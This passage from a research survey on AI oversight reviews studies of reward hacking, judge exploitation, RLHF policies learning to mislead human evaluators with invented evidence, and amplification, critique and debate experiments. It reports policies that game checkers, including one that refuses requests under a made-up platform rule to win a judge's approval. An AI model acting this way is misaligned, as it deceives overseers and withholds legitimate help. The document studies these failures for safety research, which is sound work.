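Judges can also share a reward model's biases. Lambert describes the PPO models from the 2024 experiments as wordy and "a little unhinged", despite their high length-corrected AlpacaEval scores. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, responses grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards length. The team chose its final models using length-adjusted rewards, which reduces the problem but can't catch every flaw that raises scores from both the reward model and the final judge.

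Code and mathematics tasks avoid this because tests or answer keys determine the score, but developers also have the least need for a learned reward on those tasks. The chat tasks use responses short enough for a person or model to read in full before choosing between them. None of these experiments resembles the hundred-page report, where the judge misses most of the errors, so they can't show whether fresh samples would help there or just give the policy more chances to learn what the judge overlooks.

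## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

To measure how much damage reward hacking does, researchers need accurate quality ratings at many points in a training run. Careful human ratings would cost too much, so they usually rely on a model's ratings instead.

### Gold and proxy scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design that most later studies copy. A large reward model, the gold model, stands in for true human preferences and labels pairs of responses. The experimenter trains a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels, then trains the policy against the proxy alone while tracking both scores. Because the gold score counts as the truth in this setup, the gap between the two scores shows how much the policy has gained from the proxy's errors.

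The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so choosing from 1,000 samples gives about 5.9. The gold score, relative to the starting model's, followed two simple curves:

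$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the losses that build up later. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$, where the gain is 1. That is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples. At $d = 4$ the gain is back to zero, even though the proxy score has kept rising. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so the same $d$ doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

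Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve on up to 1,000 samples and used it to accurately predict results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its two scores was no wider. This is mildly reassuring, but they compared only two policy sizes. They also warn that their curves may fail for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

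Two kinds of error shape the curves. The first is random noise. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point better. Choosing by the proxy still improves true quality, but by half as much as the scores indicate, so this kind of noise can't make the curve turn down. A downturn requires the second kind, where the proxy is systematically wrong outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

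The 2022 experiments didn't settle how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated them with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations. Going from a thousand to a million comparisons doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by about 40 per cent. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL.

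### The same curve without a reward model

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven weights on the KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

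With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. Under the loosest penalties, policies peaked after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Correcting for length changed the curves but didn't remove the decline, so the policies weren't only exploiting a preference for long summaries. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

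People labelled the training pairs but GPT-4 scored the results, so the experiment differs slightly from the gold-and-proxy design, and part of the decline could come from disagreement between the labellers and GPT-4. More troubling for a developer, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking labelled pairs reliably predicted its win rate, so both could look good while the summaries got worse.

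### Misleading human evaluators

A gold model can't show whether people would notice the flaws. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with 35 evaluators for reading-comprehension questions and 10 students for programming problems. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and its supporting argument against a long passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

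For the questions, the team trained one policy on a reward model built for the task and another on a reward model built from general chat preferences. For programming, it rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

| Setup | Change in human approval (points) | Human error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
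|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the policies' correctness, but they invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. Training on true correctness instead improved accuracy, and the policies misled people far less.

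These figures need a large caveat because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they regard as major bugs in the code. The question-answering policy received fewer than 500 tokens of stories that average about 5,000, and the reward model received none of the story. By GPT-4o's estimate, more than 85 per cent of the questions couldn't be answered from the shortened text. Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward setup with a newer model, the full text and a few smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups, although the programming setup also truncated about a third of the problems.

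In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team defended the design by arguing that many training pipelines truncate long inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is somewhat convincing, because the economist with the hundred-page report is in a similar position. But a policy that can't find the right answer has little to learn except persuasion. So the study is better evidence about training on tasks that neither the policy nor the judge can do than about ordinary RLHF.

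### When another model is the judge

Some AI judges reason in writing before they give a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares these reasoning judges with plain judges, which output only the score. The team trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce the scores of a gold judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b. They also trained the reasoning judges on the gold judge's written reasoning.

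On a fixed set of responses, plain and reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, a plain judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 8 billion scored 89.3. But training policies against the two types produced very different results. Every policy trained against a plain judge ended up with high scores from that judge and falling scores from the gold judge. Larger plain judges only delayed the decline. Neither adding a KL penalty nor giving a plain judge a scoring guide written by the gold judge prevented it.

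Policies trained against the reasoning judges also did well with the gold judge. When the team read the responses, they found that one policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a platform rule that forbade it and add a note praising its own refusal. It did this consistently in the more than 100 responses they checked by hand. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick didn't help. The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

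The gold score can itself be wrong, and an experimenter who looks only at the curves may miss this. The reasoning judges had probably picked up some of the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. With reasoning judges that never saw the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score fell as usual.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a judge easy to exploit. Kenton and colleagues argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether the size of that gap matters or only the judge's own ability. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems in 12 combinations of policy and judge, and no judge saw the correct answers. The judges accepted more and more of the policies' answers, but accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any combination. Under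 one of the weaker judges, it fell from 33 to 2 per cent. With the true answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points.

One planned comparison measured how many training steps it took for a judge to accept half of the kinds of wrong answer it would have rejected at first. A judge 6.3 times the size of its policy reached that point in about 26 steps, while a more accurate judge, only 4.9 times the size of its policy, took about 90. This suggests that the judge's ability matters more than the size gap between judge and policy. More accurate judges also ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Size was a poor guide across model families, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 37 and 85 per cent of the wrong answers they would have rejected at first.

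Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy, and the smaller one solved the problems about as well as its policy did. The experiment therefore hardly tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, where the judge is less capable than the policy.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

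A policy can learn only from responses it produces, so testing a judge in advance with worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", doesn't show which of them the policy could learn to give. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore multiplied how often the starting policy writes each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product exposure. If 1 per cent of the 256 responses in a training step are lone braces and the judge accepts 80 per cent of those, about two braces earn a reward at each step.

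To make such answers common enough to study, the team mixed 14 kinds into the policy's earlier training data. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit at least one kind, and the first it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate were right in 6 runs, and those based only on the policy's habits were right in 2. In four further runs, the team used a rule to block one kind of answer. The policy came to exploit another kind in every run, and exposure had correctly predicted which kind in three of the four.

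Exploitation happened only on hard problems, and the way GRPO calculates advantages helps to explain why. After GRPO scales the scores by their spread, a rewarded response has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one rewarded in a group of eight, but about 0.5 if six are rewarded. On a problem that the policy can rarely solve, a successful exploit may be the only rewarded response, so it has an outsized effect on training.

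The method covers only the kinds of answer the developer thinks to check. Without the added training data, only 19 of about 175,000 responses fell into any of the 14 categories, and the policy exploited none of them within 300 steps. Wang's policies made less obvious errors. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

### Why some errors do little harm

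Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate quite poor judges. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies on medical, legal and financial questions, with various models checking each answer against a list of criteria. Two low-cost choices of judge led to scores averaging 1 to 3 points below those from the best judge tested, and cut the cost of grading by about 99 per cent compared with the frontier models that scored the finished policies. But one very weak judge left the smallest policy worse than before training. An 8-billion-parameter policy also ended up worse than before training when its own starting model was the judge, even though that judge agreed fairly well with the frontier models. Liu and colleagues' results are also a reason not to treat frontier models' scores as the truth.

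Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$, purely at random. A right answer then earns a reward more often than a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

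As long as $J$ is positive, training moves the model in the right direction, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the rewards were reversed on 40 per cent of the questions, which makes $J$ equal to 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 5 to 72 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30 per cent of the questions.

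Systematic errors depend on what the response contains, so a policy can learn to cause them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted different errors in a perfect checker for arithmetic problems:

| Planted error | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, as the policy switches format |
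| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

With a correct checker, accuracy reached about 86 per cent. The two words had such different effects because a policy can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, whereas to work "python" in, it began writing imitation code and making up the output. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict the damage, because the policy drives that rate up. In one test, a checker that made strictly fewer mistakes than another did more harm.

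Errors can also be systematic without being easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that errors in real test suites persist on particular tasks, whereas studies of noise usually treat errors as random. A policy may learn a bad solution to one badly tested problem without learning a trick that works on others. In one such case, reported by Gupta and Joshi, faulty unit tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems.

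This removes most of the apparent conflict. Random errors, like the noise in Gao and colleagues' analysis, waste effort but don't reverse progress. The downturn comes from false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger. Plesner and colleagues didn't study which errors their judges made, but the cheap judges may have made few false acceptances that the policies could easily learn to trigger in the length of training used.

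### What the remedies require

Early stopping works if the developer knows when true quality peaks. In an experiment, the developer can see the peak in the gold score, but nobody has a gold score for a hard task, and Rafailov and colleagues found no dependable sign of the peak in the training statistics. The KL penalty has the same limitation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping and gave no better gold score at a given KL distance, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues give a rule for how the KL budget should grow with the data, but a developer still needs some measure of true quality to set the budget's actual size. The developer could set it on easier tasks with known answers and hope that it carries over.

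Refreshing the reward model means collecting new labels on the policy's latest responses and retraining. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add across rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a run into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$. They derived this result but didn't test it. New labels can correct the proxy's errors on responses outside its earlier training data, but not mistakes the labeller makes every time, so the method depends on accurate judgement, which labellers lack on hard tasks.

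Ensembles need no extra ground truth. The developer trains several reward models and lowers the scores of responses on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similarly pessimistic scoring reduced the damage. But this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, and a developer cannot detect an error that all the models share from their scores alone.

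Checking before training for loopholes that reward obviously worthless answers, such as a lone brace, takes little effort because nobody needs an answer key to see that they are wrong. Measuring how often a judge accepts fluent but mistaken reasoning requires the correct answers. Automatic detectors may not remove that need. Wen and colleagues tried one that had spotted deliberately planted flaws in code almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own policies.

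More capable judges stayed reliable under more optimisation in these experiments, but once a policy is more capable than every available judge, the developer has no better judge to switch to. The alternative is to give the existing judge more information, as debate is meant to do.

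## Experiments with amplification and recursive reward modelling

There is little direct evidence on amplification and recursive reward modelling. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on puzzles that an ordinary program can solve, and an OpenAI team combined it with reward modelling in 2021 to summarise books. Most later experiments test only one component, such as splitting questions or writing critiques. None compares amplification with debate on an equal budget.

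### Amplification with a programmed overseer

In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human overseer with a program. In one task, the goal is to find where an item ends up after the same reordering of 64 items is applied, for example, 40 times. The overseer queries the model $X$ for the item's position after 20 reorderings. If $X$ returns position 7, the overseer queries it for where an item in position 7 would be after 20 more, and uses the result as its final answer. For questions about a single reordering, the overseer looks up the correct result instead of querying $X$.

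Four processes run in parallel:

1. The overseer answers a sample of questions with $X$'s help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to imitate the overseer.
3. $H'$ takes the overseer's place and answers many more questions with $X$'s help.
4. $X$ learns to predict these answers directly from the questions.

$H'$ has to keep learning because the answers it gets from $X$ change during training. At first the team can solve only questions that need nothing but lookups, such as those about two or three reorderings. Once $X$ has learned those, the team can handle four to seven reorderings, then eight to fifteen, and so on. The team splits each question only once and passes the parts to $X$, so it never works through all 40 reorderings.

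| Task | What the question asks | Calls to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 reorderings | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 linked definitions | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by all the points connected to a given point | 20,000 |
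| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |

$X$ learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on correct answers. That network needed tens of millions of labelled examples, roughly a thousand times the number of calls amplification made to the overseer. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because producing the answers took about as much computation as training on them. Each answer required between 3 and 10 calls to $X$ and $H'$, but $X$ then trained on it about 10 times.

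The results show that this kind of training can be stable even though $X$'s training targets change as it learns and there is no outside reward. But the program made the overseer's job easy, because it always split questions in a way that worked and its lookups were always correct. For shortest paths, it also guarded against $X$'s mistakes by collecting two candidates for the first step, asking $X$ how far each was from the destination and keeping the closer one. A human overseer would have to think of such checks. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them when the splits are messy.

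### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used human judges and a harder task, training GPT-3 to summarise novels. Properly checking one summary means reading the book. A fixed program cuts each book into about 200 passages. The model summarises each passage, then summarises those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, repeating this until one summary covers the whole book, usually after four layers. The same model writes the summaries at every layer, and its input also includes as many of that layer's earlier summaries as fit.

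People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the team trained a reward model on these comparisons. Each summary received its own reward, and no reward passed between layers. The method is a form of both amplification and recursive reward modelling because the lower-level summaries help people judge a higher-level one without reading the book. It is only a partial version because a program decides how to split the task and no model learns to summarise a book in one step.

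To evaluate the system, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15 per cent scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's were much worse.

Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting a whole-book summary would cost over 50 times as much as collecting an example of a single task in the tree. Reading a book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, whereas a single task took minutes. But each book contains more than 200 of these tasks. Writing 200 summaries at six and a half minutes each would take nearly 22 hours, longer than reading the book. The saving therefore depends on the model learning from only a sample of the tasks.

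Training on only the opening of each book (about a dozen passages and the summary that combines them) worked about as well as training on the whole tree of summaries. Reward modelling saved more time, because a comparison took about 1.8 minutes, less than writing a summary. In a test on single passages with a smaller model, 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons gave better results than 20,000 written summaries.

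The factor of 50 is an estimate of labelling time. The team never trained a model on whole-book summaries, so it could not measure the saving at equal quality. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once. Current models can read an entire novel, which removes one reason for splitting the text, but a person checking the summary still has to read the book or rely on help.

### How errors and lost context move up the tree

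In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. At the next layer, the labeller sees this summary and not the passage. Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, so a summary that repeated this mistake could earn full marks.

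Errors like this accumulate. Whole-book summaries received clearly lower ratings than the summaries at any single layer. Poor summaries also make the labels less reliable, since labellers agreed less often when the text they worked from was incoherent.

A book's meaning can also get lost without anyone making a mistake. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter. A growing resentment between two characters may show only in details that are each too small for a chapter summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Letting labellers consult the original text might have caught some of these failures. Wu and colleagues liked the idea but kept to the simpler design, partly because GPT-3 could process so little text at once.

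The last large model the team trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, although more training on the upper layers should have helped. They suggested several possible causes, including poor settings and noisy labels, and couldn't rule out a bug.

### Splitting real questions

Ought, a research organisation, ran the 2020 experiments in which each person judged one step of an argument. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes later work at Ought, in which developers decided how to split a task and language models answered the parts. For example, to find out what placebo a medical trial used, a program might first list the experiments in the paper and then ask a language model about each one.

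These programs beat simpler ones on all three tasks. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent in describing placebos, from 53 to 70 in judging whether participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38 to 69 in answering questions about language-processing papers. But the developers could trace each failure to a step and fix it because they had the correct answers while they worked, which an overseer in amplification would not have. Reppert and colleagues also say that splitting the tasks helped mostly by making better use of long documents, which matters less for models that read long documents well.

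Answering every subquestion correctly doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the overall question. Reppert and colleagues cite Press and colleagues (2022), who found that when language models answered all of a question's subquestions correctly, they still got the overall question wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

EleutherAI, a research group, measured how quickly accuracy falls as problems get deeper, using arithmetic that GPT-3 could rarely do in one go. Writing out the intermediate steps raised accuracy from 15 to 66 per cent on the simplest expressions, but only from 2 to 17 per cent on expressions with three levels of nesting. On problems where each calculation depended on two others, accuracy when the problems were split up fell from 22 per cent at one level to 6 at two and 1 at three. One would expect this steeper drop on branching problems if every part has to be right. Current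 models can do such sums easily, so the figures are out of date.

Splitting a question can also make a model's reasoning easier to check. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in writing. In the other two methods, it answers subquestions, either in one continuous text or in separate conversations that don't include the original question. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One test of faithfulness inserts a mistake into the reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes, as it should if the model relies on the reasoning. Another adds a misleading hint, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user.

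| Method | Accuracy | Answers that change after an inserted mistake | Change in accuracy with a misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate conversations | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Using separate conversations protects the model from the hint because the subquestions usually don't contain it. It also removes useful context, which probably explains the loss of about 4 points in accuracy. Amplification splits questions in a similar way, so it may have the same trade-off. The model dates from 2023, and the size of the trade-off may be different in newer models.

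Results with newer models are very uneven. Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced recursive language models, in which a supervising model passes pieces of a problem to other model calls. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *DAR* on questions about tax law and airline baggage fees, using the same model as supervisor and worker. They compared it with putting all the rules in the prompt and with an agent that searches the rules itself.

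| Model and task | All rules in the prompt | Agent that searches the rules | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, tax calculations | 54.3 | 69.2 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1, baggage fees | 86.3 | 88.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.1, yes-or-no tax questions | 70.0 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, tax calculations | 24.9 | 14.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder, yes-or-no tax questions | 59.1 | 76.6 | 69.7 |

The yes-or-no rows give F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, and the other rows give percentages correct. Recursion improved Qwen3-Coder's yes-or-no answers by about 11 points, but the searching agent improved them by more, so the gain may have come from looking up the rules rather than delegating. Recursion may have hurt the tax calculations so much more because one wrong figure makes the result wrong, while a yes-or-no answer can still be right despite some errors, but the experiment doesn't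 test that explanation. It also limited the supervisor to 10 rounds and 50 calls to workers, and GPT-5.1 ran with extended reasoning turned off, so a better-tuned system might do well where this one failed.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested splitting tasks with human raters. The 416 raters judged questions about facts, bias, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. In one condition, Gemini split the task into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. In amplification, the overseer splits the task instead.

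Majority verdicts from groups of three raters were right 62.5 per cent of the time without help and 64.5 per cent with it. However, on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. The overall gain came from questions that Gemini got right. On one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that the assistance may not have caused the difference between conditions. If it did, this kind of help makes evaluators worse at their main job, catching the model's mistakes.

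### Model-written critiques

One possible helper in recursive reward modelling is a critic, a model that points out flaws. Confirming a reported bug in a long program is usually much easier than finding it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. For example, a model criticised a summary for describing a story's setting as a medieval kingdom when the kingdom was in a video game. People who could see the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. Some summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had planted to mislead readers, and people with critiques also found these flaws 50 per cent more often.

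The planted flaws are stronger evidence, because a longer list of flaws could contain more trivial complaints. Neither result shows how much people improved at choosing the better of two summaries, the judgement used to train a reward model.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticise than those of smaller models. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' ability to describe a flaw in an answer was catching up with their ability to tell that the answer was flawed as they grew. The models may therefore have recognised flaws that they didn't describe, and an evaluator who depends on critiques would miss those flaws.

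Critics can also invent flaws. Saunders and colleagues' models had to write a critique even when the summary was perfect, so they also learned to predict whether an answer had any flaws and whether a critique was valid. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critics for computer code and found that they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone. Counting only the real flaws a critic finds would overstate how much it helps.

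### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than an answer, a critique of that critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), using 32 people and multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered the questions. Others compared two of these answers and gave their own verdict, a third group compared two of the verdicts, and so on.

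Accuracy rose at each level. On school mathematics it went from 66 per cent for a single answer to 83, 91 and then 94 per cent. Part of the rise comes from extra work, because a verdict on two verdicts takes five people's work. A simple vote among five separate answers was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the verdict on two verdicts, so the structure itself added about 9 points. On civil-service exam questions it added only about 2 points, or one or two questions out of 64.

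The team then gave people answers and critiques from Qwen2.5 models, on questions that the models answered better than the participants did:

| Task and model | Person alone | Comparing answers | Comparing critiques | Comparing critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
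| English, 72B model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the average of the model outputs at the level below. This is encouraging because the models were better at the task itself. But the last step lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. These drops were only one to three questions each and may be chance, but the results show no steady improvement with each extra level.

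The participants could also read the question and the original answers at every level. If the answer were a hundred-page report, a judge might have to rely on the critiques alone, and this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

Models were poor at the same exercise. Wen and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5 14B often got wrong. When the model had to compare one right and one wrong input, it reached the right answer 56 per cent of the time when comparing answers and 52 per cent at the highest level. When both inputs were wrong, it almost never recovered. For now, replacing the people in this process with such models would therefore remove most of the benefit.

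### Weak critics and repeated rounds

No published experiment appears to run repeated rounds of amplification, with questions split into parts, on a modern language model. The closest is probably *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses a critic in place of subquestions. A strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The two models together serve as the amplified team, and the strong model then learns to do as well as the pair does, without the critic.

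Before any training, critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on a test of following detailed instructions, and from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent on graduate-level science questions. The baseline model had no chance to revise its answers, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the critique.

A further test supports this suspicion for the instructions. Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed. The chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts was still 88.0 per cent, compared with 77.8 per cent without critiques and 90.8 per cent with the normal ones. On the science questions, the harmful critiques removed the gain, so the content of the critique seems to matter more there.

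The team samples eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises them. The team keeps a critique for training only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. The strong model then learns to assign each token, without seeing the critique, the same probability it would assign if the critique were visible. In the next round, the updated model writes new answers and the weak model criticises those.

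The filter requires the right answer, although the critic doesn't. An overseer wouldn't have that answer on the tasks for which people propose amplification, and Jin and colleagues don't report what happens without it.

Instruction-following accuracy rose from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent within two passes through the data. On 121 held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent after six rounds, then fell to 39.3 per cent by the tenth. More rounds didn't steadily improve accuracy on this harder task, even though the correct answers were available to filter the critiques.

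## Judging experiments on whether debate helps a weaker judge

Debate is meant to give a judge better information than an unopposed model would. Researchers can test this without training any models. In a judging study, they instruct existing models, or people, to argue for different answers to a question whose correct answer the researchers know. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the arguments and picks an answer. The researchers compare how often judges are right after a debate, after consultancy (where one model argues unopposed), and with no help.

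The judge can be weaker than the debaters in two ways. In hidden-text studies, only the debaters can read the document, so the judge depends on them for the facts. In other studies, everyone sees the same material, but the judge reasons less well. An economist assessing a hundred-page report may have both problems, with no time to read the studies behind it and perhaps too little knowledge of statistics to spot a mistake in them. A debate can help with the first problem just by showing the judge the right passage. The second is harder because the judge has to follow an argument about material it has already failed to understand.

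### Questions about a story the judge can't read

Most hidden-text studies use QuALITY, a set of difficult comprehension questions about long texts. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first results with it in 2022, from two studies in which people wrote the arguments and other people judged them. Each side had one turn in the first study and two in the second. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports that neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

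Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates and skilled debaters. They recruited 19 people at New York University, most from its debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories, roughly 28,000 characters long, that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to end the debate.

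Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates between people and 74 per cent after consultancies with people (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78 per cent of the time after debate and 80 per cent after consultancy, which is no real difference. Debate seems not to have helped there because GPT-4 was worse at misleading judges, so an opponent had less to contribute. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4.

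The mistakes fit this explanation. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply that evidence. Many of the mistakes in debates looked fixable. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in a third the judge had stopped too early.

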